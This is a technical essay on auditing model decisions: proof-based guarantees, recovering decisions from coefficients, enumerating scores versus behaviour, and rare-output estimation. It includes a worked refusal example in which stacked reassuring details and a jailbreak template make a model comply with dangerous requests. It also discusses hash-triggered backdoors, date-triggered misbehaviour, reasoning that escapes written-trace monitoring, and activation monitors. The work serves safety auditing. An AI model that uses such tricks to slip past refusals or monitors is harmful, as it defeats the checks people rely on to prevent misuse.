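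The most direct program runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million. Shorter proofs use an explanation of how the models work. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1, and then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the four numbers hardly matters, so one proof assumes the worst possible order and checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

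| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.9% |
| At most three distinct numbers per input | 34 million | 95.3% |
| A shorter proof that uses more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The models' true accuracy is 99.9%, almost 30 percentage points above the bound from the shortest proof in the table. The difference comes from the parts of the model that the explanation leaves out. A proof has to assume that these parts all push the logit gap in the harmful direction, but in practice they partly cancel. If a hundred unexplained parts each shift the gap by 0.1 in random directions, the total shift is typically about 1, but a proof that uses only their sizes must allow for 10. Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation of unstructured error as a main obstacle to proofs about larger models.

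A wrong explanation weakens the guarantee such a proof gives, but can't make the proof false. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using these proofs to grade explanations by the accuracy they guarantee and the length of the proof. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), later researchers obtained meaningful guarantees for transformers trained on modular addition and other group operations, and more detailed explanations gave better bounds. All of these models are still tiny compared with a language model. The paper also proposes building proofs from crosscoders, a variant of sparse autoencoders whose features are shared across layers.

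### Recovering a decision from its low-order coefficients

Someone who sees only decisions faces the reverse problem. If the score is additive, Chow's theorem implies that the constant and first-order coefficients are enough to identify the decision. In 1990 Bruck extended the theorem, with the same proof, to scores of any degree d, for which the coefficients up to order d are enough.

An auditor can estimate these coefficients by averaging over examples of the model's behaviour, but the estimates will contain errors, and Chow's proof applies only when two sets of coefficients are exactly equal. The following calculation shows what happens when they nearly match.

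Let f be the sign of a score p of degree d with a root-mean-square size of 1, and let g be any other decision. Let δ be the Euclidean distance between their coefficients up to order d. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of (f − g) · p is at most δ. This product is zero where f and g agree, and 2|p| where they differ. If they differ on a fraction ε of inputs, the margin |p| averages at most δ/(2ε) on those inputs. For example, if δ = 0.001 and the decisions differ on 1% of inputs, the average margin there is at most 0.05.

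If p is roughly normal, few inputs have such a small margin, and ε is at most about 0.9√δ. A distance of 0.01 then guarantees that the decisions agree on at least about 91% of inputs. For an additive score over a million features, estimating the coefficients closely enough to reach that distance takes about ten billion random examples, because the squared errors of the million estimates add up.

The hard case is a score that is very close to zero on many inputs, such as x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃. *Degree-d Chow Parameters Robustly Determine Degree-d PTFs (and Algorithmic Applications)* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2018) proves that close coefficients still imply similar decisions, for any fixed degree and regardless of the number of features. The proof shows that if a score is tiny on many inputs, another polynomial of degree d is exactly zero on almost all of them. In the example, x₁ + x₂ is such a polynomial.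 If f and g differed on many inputs despite having close coefficients, the same reasoning would produce more and more polynomials that are zero on nearly all the disagreements. Eventually the inputs where all these polynomials are zero would be too few to include that many disagreements, which is a contradiction.

The price is an enormous constant. The required accuracy of the coefficients shrinks like the inverse of the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Diakonikolas and Kane expect that the true requirement is far milder. For additive scores, they cite a much better result by De, Diakonikolas, Feldman and Servedio, in which two decisions at distance ε have coefficients that differ by at least ε^(C · log²(1/ε)) for some constant C. (Distance here is the average of |f − g|, or twice the fraction of inputs on which the decisions differ.)

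These theorems also lead to an algorithm that finds a suitable score. It starts with a score of zero and repeats three steps:

1. Cut off the current score at −1 and +1, so that it stays within the range of a decision.
2. Estimate the coefficients of the result up to order d.
3. If they are close enough to the target coefficients, stop and use the sign of the score. Otherwise, add a fraction of the differences to the score's own coefficients.

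For a fixed accuracy and degree d, the time this takes grows roughly as n^(2d), where n is the number of features. With a million features, that means 10¹² steps for an additive score and 10²⁴ for a score with pairs. These figures must also be multiplied by a constant, which is extremely large for pairs in the current proof.

### Choosing the inputs

An auditor who can choose which inputs to test may learn more from each answer, but still needs many tests when there are many features. Suppose the feature strengths are normally distributed and the decision is a halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin. The number of noticeably different halfspaces grows roughly as (1/ε)^n, where n is the number of features and ε is the permitted share of errors. Each test has only two outcomes, so it can at best halve the number of remaining candidates. *Fast Quantum Algorithms for Learning Linear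 Threshold Functions* uses this to derive a lower bound of order n · log(1/ε) on the number of tests. For a million features and 1% error, that is several million tests if the constant is near 1, even if the auditor chooses each test using all earlier answers.

The bound assumes that some halfspace fits the decision perfectly. If none does, the auditor can look for the halfspace with the fewest errors. If the auditor has only random examples, the standard method is again to fit a polynomial. *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (2026) puts the number of coefficients at n^(C/ε²), compared with about n for a halfspace. With C = 1, a million features and ε = 0.1, the polynomial would have 10⁶⁰⁰ coefficients. The paper also describes a way to extract a halfspace from the polynomial.

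When the learner can choose inputs, the exponent of n need not depend on ε. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) quotes an algorithm that comes within ε of the best halfspace using a number of examples and tests polynomial in n/ε. Its running time is also polynomial in n/ε, plus a term of (1/ε)^(C/ε⁶). This term doesn't depend on n, the number of features, but with C = 1 and ε = 0.1 it has a million digits. The algorithm can therefore handle many features, but it is impractical at high accuracy.

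Errors in the records matter less when the features are on/off and a halfspace fits the uncorrupted data. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the first fully polynomial-time method for this setting that tolerates corrupted examples. If a fraction η of the examples is corrupt, the method's error is at most a fixed power of η, plus ε.

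### Different weights, same decisions

Even a complete record of a model's decisions doesn't determine its weights. With on/off features, the weights can often be changed by much more than a common scaling factor without changing any decision. For example, if each feature is 1 or −1, the score 100x₁ + 99x₂ + 2x₃ always has the same sign as x₁ + x₂ + x₃. When the first two features agree, they determine the sign. When they differ, their contributions sum to 1 or −1, so the third feature determines it. All three features therefore have equal influence on the decision, although the third has a fiftieth of the weight of the first.

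Decisions don't even show whether the score is additive. Since x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is always at least 1 in size, adding ½x₁x₂x₃ to it changes no decision. Finding an additive score that reproduces a model's behaviour proves that the decision has threshold degree 1, but the model's own score may still contain interactions.

Graded features leave less freedom to change the weights without changing the decisions. If the features' strengths follow a normal distribution, any two halfspaces with different directions disagree on some inputs, so the decisions determine an additive score's weights up to a common factor. But this requires knowing in advance that the score is additive, because the cube of an additive score has the same sign as the score and therefore gives the same decisions.

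Sampled tokens contain more information than argmax choices. An auditor can run the same prompt many times to estimate the probabilities of two tokens, then convert these to log-odds. At temperature 1, the log-odds equal the score. If the score is additive, n + 1 suitable prompts give enough equations to solve for every weight.

The number of runs needed to estimate the log-odds depends on the probability. When the two tokens are equally likely, about 400 runs give the log-odds to within roughly 0.1. At log-odds of −8, where the first token has a probability of 0.03%, the same accuracy takes about 300,000 runs. If the model always outputs the more likely token, an auditor can learn only the sign of the log-odds, even by repeating the prompt many times.

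### The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem

An auditor who can't recover every weight might still hope to find one feature that matters. In 2008, work on quantum computing by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis led to a conjecture that certain scores must have such a feature. Turturean (2026) proved it in November 2026 in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*. An unreleased Anthropic model found the proof in a research system at the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI). According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and the proof checker Lean accepted it.

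For a graded score, the influence of a feature is the average of the square of half the change in the score when that feature flips. In an additive score, this is the square of the feature's weight. Turturean's theorem covers every score of degree at most d whose values lie between −1 and 1. If its variance is v, some feature has an influence of at least

0.00008 · v^(5/2) / d⁶

The bound doesn't depend on the number of features. For a score of degree 2 and variance ¼, at least one feature must change the score by at least 0.0004 in root-mean-square terms when flipped. Earlier bounds for general scores shrank exponentially with the degree d.

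When the score is additive, the sizes of its weights add up to at most 1, because the score is bounded. The variance is the sum of the squared weights, which is at most the largest size times the sum of the sizes, and so at most the largest size. The largest weight is therefore at least v in size, and its influence is at least v².

For higher degrees, the proof turns the score into a decision and uses its margins. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, explain the argument in these steps:

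1. At each input, assign every feature a non-negative cost, so that flipping any set of features changes the score by at most the total of their costs. Agarwal and Ben-David proved that for a bounded score of degree d, the costs at each input need to add up to no more than a constant times d².
2. Choose a threshold t near the score's mean, and consider the decision whether the score exceeds t. Changing this decision requires a change in the score at least as large as the margin. Dividing the costs by the margin therefore gives costs for the decision, where every set of flips that changes the outcome has a total of at least 1.
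3. Apply a new inequality, which is the main part of the proof. For each of the two outcomes, take the average over all inputs of 1 divided by the total cost, counting only inputs with that outcome. The largest influence on the decision is at least four times the product of these two averages. (Influence here is the probability that flipping the feature changes the decision.)
4. Average over a range of thresholds to turn the influence on the decisions into influence on the score.

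Inputs close to the threshold have a very high cost for the decision, but they contribute almost nothing in step 3 because it uses the inverse of the cost. A bound based on the highest cost would fail because that cost may be enormous. Blanc and colleagues note that the inequality in step 3 is exact for a decision that copies a single feature.

The theorem also implies that a procedure can estimate a bounded low-degree score on most inputs by reading only some of the features. The procedure reads the most influential feature, fixes it at its observed value, and repeats this on the remaining score until that score hardly varies. Aaronson and Ambainis wanted this result because a quantum algorithm that reads its input T times outputs yes with a probability that is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary algorithm can therefore imitate the quantum algorithm on most inputs with a number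 of readings polynomial in T.

Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026), in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*, apply a similar procedure to the decision itself. They take a score between 0 and 1 with degree d and variance v, set aside inputs whose scores are within v/4 of the mean, and ask whether each remaining input scores above or below the mean. Reading at most about d⁶/v⁵ features gives the right answer on all but a fraction v/16 of inputs. With degree 2 and variance 0.1, this is 6.4 million features before including the unspecified constant, so it would save nothing for a model with a million features.

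Turturean's theorem assumes that every feature is present half the time. *Distributional Variants of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (2026) shows that the conjecture for such inputs is equivalent to versions in which each feature is present with some other fixed probability, or in which a fixed number of features is present. The proof of the conjecture therefore also covers rare features, although the guaranteed influence weakens as they become rarer.

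A more serious limitation for logits is that the score must be bounded and still have substantial variance. The average of n features lies between −1 and 1 and has degree 1, but its variance is only 1/n. With a million features, the variance is one millionth, and flipping any one feature changes the average by just two millionths. Multiplying the average by √n would raise the variance to 1, but the score could then be as large as 1,000. Taking the sign of the average also raises the variance to 1 and keeps the values bounded, but the result is majority, whose degree is n.

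## Should enumeration cover scores or final behaviour?

An auditor who wants a complete list of what a model can do could list the terms of its scores or the terms of its decisions. The list for scores may be short, but harm comes from outcomes, which scores alone don't show. The list for decisions describes outcomes directly, but it may be far too long to write down.

### A refusal decision over 30 features

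Take a prompt in which 30 features are active, and consider every way of leaving some of them in and removing the rest, as Ma and colleagues did with 16. Feature 1 marks the request as dangerous. The other 29 are reassuring details, such as a claim to be a doctor or a mention of a novel. The score is the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure":

24x₁ − (x₂ + x₃ + … + x₃₀)

The model refuses when the score is positive and complies when it is negative. On all but 872 of the 2³⁰ combinations (about 1.07 billion), it refuses exactly when the request is dangerous. In 436 of the exceptions, the model complies with a dangerous request that has at least 27 of the 29 reassuring details. These are the forbidden combinations the auditor wants to know about. In the other 436, the model refuses a harmless request that has at most two reassuring details.

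If all combinations are equally likely, the model complies with a dangerous request about 0.8 times in a million.

### The case for listing the scores

The argument for enumerating scores has three premises: scores are of low order in the chosen features, low-order terms are few enough to list, and the readout is a short rule that the developer knows exactly. If they hold, anyone with the list can compute the model's choice for every combination of features. The refusal score takes 31 numbers, including the constant of zero. The interactions that the sign creates need no entries because applying the sign to the score recreates them.

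Measurements partly support the first premise. Single features explain most of the variation in late-layer logits, but the remaining few per cent can matter a lot for a rare outcome.

A more basic objection is that a score may be simple only in terms of the last layer's features. The sum of hidden units that computes parity is additive in those units, but it is a single enormous product in the original features. The auditor can respond by listing how each layer's features depend on those of the layer before. With 50 layers of a million features each, the list has about 5 × 10¹³ possible connections between neighbouring layers, which is more than anyone could read but far fewer than the 10¹²⁵ terms that majority needs. However, this list rewrites the network with features in place of neurons, so working out which inputs lead to a given outcome is about as hard as it was for the network itself.

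The second premise must also hold when the model computes one score per token at every step of a reply. Extra steps don't lengthen the list, because the output layer uses the same weights each time. A table for a million features and 100,000 tokens has 10¹¹ entries. If every logit comes from a shared vector of 4,096 numbers, the auditor can instead store the features' directions and the tokens' directions separately, which takes about 4.5 billion numbers. Either version gives the next token for any set of active features, but not a whole reply, because each chosen token changes the features at the next step, and those changes need a separate list.

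The premise about the readout is the safest of the three, and it gives another reason to enumerate scores. Suppose the log-odds of a harmful token are −12. The model samples it about 6 times in a million at temperature 1 and about 2,500 times in a million at temperature 2. A list of probabilities would therefore be out of date if a user changed the temperature, but a list of scores would still be correct.

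Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The list lets the auditor compute the outcome for a given combination, but the auditor wants to know whether any combination leads to a forbidden outcome.

### Searching for a combination that crosses the threshold

For one additive score, the search is easy. In the refusal example, the auditor marks the request as dangerous and gives every other feature the value that lowers the score. With all 29 details present, the score is 24 − 29 = −5, so the model complies. One pass through the weights is enough, even for a million features. If the lowest possible score had been positive, the same pass would have proved that no forbidden combination exists. A cap on the number of present features adds little work, because the auditor can rank the features by how much they lower the score and choose the highest-ranked ones up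 to the cap.

Other restrictions can change the answer. Suppose three of the details are that the text is in English, German or French, and a text can be in only one language. At most 27 details can then be present together, and only 3 of the 436 forbidden combinations remain. With four languages, none remain. Groups of mutually exclusive details are easy to handle, because the auditor picks the best member of each group. But if arbitrary pairs of details exclude each other, finding the largest set that can occur together is the maximum independent set problem, which is NP-hard. Every known method for solving it takes exponential time in the worst case.

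Argmax makes the search hard even when the features are unrestricted. If token A has a constant logit of 0 and a rival has the logit −2 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃, the rival's logit is 1 when all three features are absent and at most −1 otherwise. A therefore beats this rival exactly when at least one of the three features is present. Reversing the sign of a variable changes "present" to "absent" for that feature. With many rivals of this kind, A wins only if all of their conditions hold. Deciding whether any combination of features satisfies them all is 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, even though every logit is a sum of at most three features and a constant.

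Grivas and colleagues used linear programming to find tokens that can't win, but here it can only prove that A never wins, not that A sometimes does. If no vector of real numbers makes A win, no on/off combination does either, but if some real vector does, there may or may not be an on/off combination that does too.

Finding the highest value of even a single score can be hard when the score includes pairs of features. Suppose the score contains −xᵢxⱼ for certain pairs. Each of these terms adds 1 when its two features differ and subtracts 1 when they match. To maximise the score, the auditor has to choose which features are present so that as many of these pairs as possible have one feature present and one absent. This is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard. When every pair has a positive coefficient, however, a minimum-cut algorithm finds the highest score quickly, whatever the weights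 of the single features.

These results concern the worst case. A computer that checks a million combinations a second can check all 2³⁰ combinations of 30 features in 18 minutes, but 60 features would take it 36,500 years. Modern solvers are often much faster than checking every combination. However, if a solver runs out of time without finding a forbidden combination, one may still exist.

### The case for listing behaviour

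Users receive words, not logits, and any harm comes from those words or the actions they set off. A score's scale is also meaningless without the threshold and the other terms. The danger feature's weight of 24 almost determines the refusal decision, because the 29 details rarely add up to more than that. If there were instead 100,000 details of weight 1, their sum would have a standard deviation of about 316, and a weight of 24 would hardly matter.

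An auditor who reads a list of scores might spend time on entries that never affect a decision. A list of final behaviour would leave those entries out and would be the same for any two models that behave identically.

This list is too long. In the refusal example, as with majority, only interactions of odd order can appear, but that still allows 536,870,912 terms. Nearly all of the weight is on x₁, whose coefficient is 0.9999984. The other terms share about three millionths of the total weight. An auditor who stopped after capturing 99.999% of the weight would list only x₁, which amounts to "refuse when the request is dangerous", and would miss all 436 forbidden combinations.

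The same thing happens with any rare behaviour, because the constant term has nearly all of the weight. If the behaviour occurs once in a million inputs, all the other terms together have less than four millionths of the weight.

Instead of using products of features, the auditor could describe the decision by listing the smallest forbidden combinations, each of which consists of the danger feature and 27 details. There are 406 of these, and the other 30 forbidden combinations only add details to them. But this list is short only because the threshold is near the end of the range. If 15 details were enough to make the model comply, there would be 77,558,760 smallest combinations. One sentence would still describe them all, because the 29 details have equal weights. With unequal weights, the shortest description may well be the score.

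Testing is the other way to study behaviour directly, and it needs no list of terms. But a test of 65,536 random combinations with the danger feature present has about a 5% chance of including even one that is forbidden.

### Adding margins, or keeping only low-order coefficients

One compromise is to list the terms of the score along with the distribution of its margin, which shows how often inputs come near the threshold. When the request is dangerous, the refusal score has a mean of 24 and a standard deviation of √29, or 5.4, so the model complies only when the score is about 4.5 standard deviations below its mean. A normal curve with this mean and standard deviation gives a compliance rate of 4.2 in a million, which is five times the true rate because the distribution is close to normal in the bulk but not in the tail.

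The exact distribution is easy to compute if the features are independent. The auditor starts with a table of possible totals, adds one feature at a time and updates the probability of each total. This remains practical for unequal weights if they are rounded to a moderate number of steps. Independence is a much bigger assumption than rounding. Suppose a popular jailbreak template includes 27 of the details and appears in one dangerous request in 10,000. The model then complies with at least 100 dangerous requests in a million, more than 100 times the rate for independent features, even though the weights are the same. The auditor therefore needs margins from realistic inputs, but there are few such inputs to measure in the part of the distribution that matters most.

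The other compromise is to list only the decision's low-order coefficients. If the score is additive, the constant and the single-feature coefficients identify the decision, by Chow's theorem. In the refusal example, the constant is 0, the danger feature's coefficient is 0.9999984 and each detail's coefficient is −0.0000014. The 29 detail coefficients distinguish this model from one that refuses every dangerous request.

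They are very hard to measure from behaviour. Estimating one of them to within a third of its size by averaging random examples takes about 4.5 trillion examples, over 4,000 times the number of combinations. An auditor who suspects that x₁ dominates can subtract it from each decision before averaging, which reduces the number needed to about 15 million. For rare outcomes, margins look like the better thing to enumerate, provided somebody can estimate the tail. Researchers have tried to do this in small language models.

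### Low-probability estimation

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to predict how often a model's argmax would be a particular rare token. Both worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to explain neural networks mathematically. They studied rare outputs because a failure too rare to appear in tests can become common when the inputs change. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

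They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight precisely defined distributions of input text. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs, and selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. With that many runs, plain sampling would usually find no examples of the selected token and estimate its probability as zero.

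Two of the four methods search for inputs using importance sampling. They change the text to make the target token more likely, count how often that token gets the highest score, and correct for having chosen favourable inputs. One uses gradients to adjust each position in the text independently, and the other changes the text through a random walk.

The remaining two methods work from the model's internals and don't need to find an input that produces the token. The simpler one records the target's logit minus the highest logit, fits a normal curve to this margin and uses the curve to estimate the chance that the margin reaches zero. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each final activation into a part that favours the target and a remainder. It then combines every target-favouring part with every remainder, which turns 65,536 activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.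 This step assumes that the two parts are independent.

Searching for inputs worked better than either internal method. The normal-curve method was the weakest of the four, hardly better than giving every token the same estimate. The search method that treats positions independently did better on the smaller models, while the random walk did better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton suggest that larger models depend more on combinations of tokens.

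The ranking isn't settled, however. Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities, partly because their measure of error is infinite for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that nobody would have those probabilities in a real audit. They repeated the comparison on the same distributions with a measure that stays finite at zero. Without the adjustment, the search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Quadratic Logit Decomposition never returned zero, but it tended to overestimate.

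Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that approaches the threshold in stages:

1. Generate many activations that resemble the model's own, and compute the target token's margin for each.
2. Keep the activations with the highest margins and record what share of the total they are.
3. Copy the survivors and move the copies around at random, rejecting any move that takes the margin below the current level.
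4. Repeat with a higher level until the margin reaches zero, then multiply the recorded shares.

If each stage keeps one activation in eight, ten stages reach a probability of about one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, as they might in a safety audit, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because overestimating was then an advantage.

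The shape of the tail mattered here, as it does in the refusal example. Parulekar and Liu assumed a distribution with heavier tails than a normal curve. In their tuning runs, a normal distribution gave a median loss about five times as high. Some estimates were still far too low, which they traced to assumed tails that didn't match the model's real activations. The true values are uncertain too, since a token with a probability of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion samples.

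The experiments show that the internals of a small model contain usable information about rare choices. But the targets were ordinary tokens in models with at most four layers, and predicting those is a long way from estimating how often a large model would help with a dangerous request. The experiments also treat the model's choice as fixed once the input is given. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues study the other source of rare outcomes, the randomness of sampling. For a fixed question, they steer a model's activations to make harmful replies more common, sample from the steered model and reweight the results to estimate how often the original model would reply harmfully.

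### Estimating without finding an example

The probability of a behaviour can be easy to estimate even when examples are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that misbehaves only if the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit fingerprint, matches one particular value. Finding such an input would mean inverting the hash, which is infeasible, but anyone who recognises the check can estimate that a random input passes it with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. An auditor who can't list a single trigger could therefore still be confident that nobody will trigger the behaviour by accident. Whoever planted the check may already have a matching input, though, and could trigger it deliberately.

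Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simpler case. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ samples to estimate this, but someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition's probability separately with about three million samples in total. This reduction depends entirely on the conditions being independent, as the jailbreak template shows.

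The Alignment Research Center's broader conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation, no larger than the network itself, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. The algorithm has to reason from the network's structure instead of generalising from test runs. The center expects such algorithms to do much better than sampling on highly structured networks.

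One of the first problems it worked on was estimating the size of an intersection of halfspaces that face in random directions. This resembles argmax, because the region where a given token wins is also an intersection of halfspaces. The method starts with the constant 1 and takes the halfspaces one at a time. At each step it multiplies the current polynomial by the next halfspace's 0/1 function and keeps only the best low-degree approximation to the result. With 1,000 variables and as much time as a million samples would take, the highest degree it can use is 2. The method is close to the proposal to keep only low-order coefficients, and averaged over random halfspaces it is at least as accurate as sampling. The researchers had no general solution for halfspaces shaped by training, as they would be in a real output layer.

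In May 2026 the same organisation extended the approach to whole networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) follow the distribution of activations from layer to layer without running the network on any input. They describe each distribution by its averages, how pairs of units vary together, and similar statistics for larger groups. For rare events, they use groups of up to three units and make the network's last step a threshold, so the average output is the probability of crossing it.

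For a network with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method took about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below one in 5,695. The method's typical error stayed under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than that, about two in a million, and it beat every alternative tested down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times smaller. It never lists the interactions that the threshold creates. A low-order description of the scores is enough, because the threshold comes in only at the end.

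The guarantee doesn't hold for trained networks, because the theory relies on random weights. Depth is also a problem, since the most detailed version did worse than sampling at this width when the network had eight hidden layers. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, and training has yet to be covered. Wu and colleagues expect that trained networks will require access to the training process, to separate the structure training created from what is still random.

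According to *Competing with sampling*, such an explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, so an algorithm would interpret it. This answers the objection that a layer-by-layer list merely rewrites the network, because nobody has to read the list. The auditor would get a probability instead of a catalogue of combinations, and would have to trust the algorithm.

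In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the organisation that year, considers it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation. He sees a less than 50% chance that finding explanations is not much harder than training the network. He gives the organisation about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

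### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team aimed for something close to a complete list before the shift towards nearer-term safety work that it announced in December 2026. Lindsey describes the old agenda as decomposing models into interpretable components and explaining how these interact to produce behaviour. Lindsey also reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult.

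The need for other tools had also become more urgent. Developers rely partly on reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and a similar finding by OpenAI about GPT-6 Astra. Investigators of recent incidents, including attacks on real computer systems, also wanted to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

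Part of the team's answer is to monitor activations while the model runs. Anthropic now uses production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, although Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

A monitor has to check only the current input, so it doesn't need to search for combinations. In the refusal example, it could raise an alarm whenever the danger feature is active and the model is about to comply. That rule would catch all 436 forbidden combinations without anyone listing them, as long as the danger feature is active for every dangerous request.
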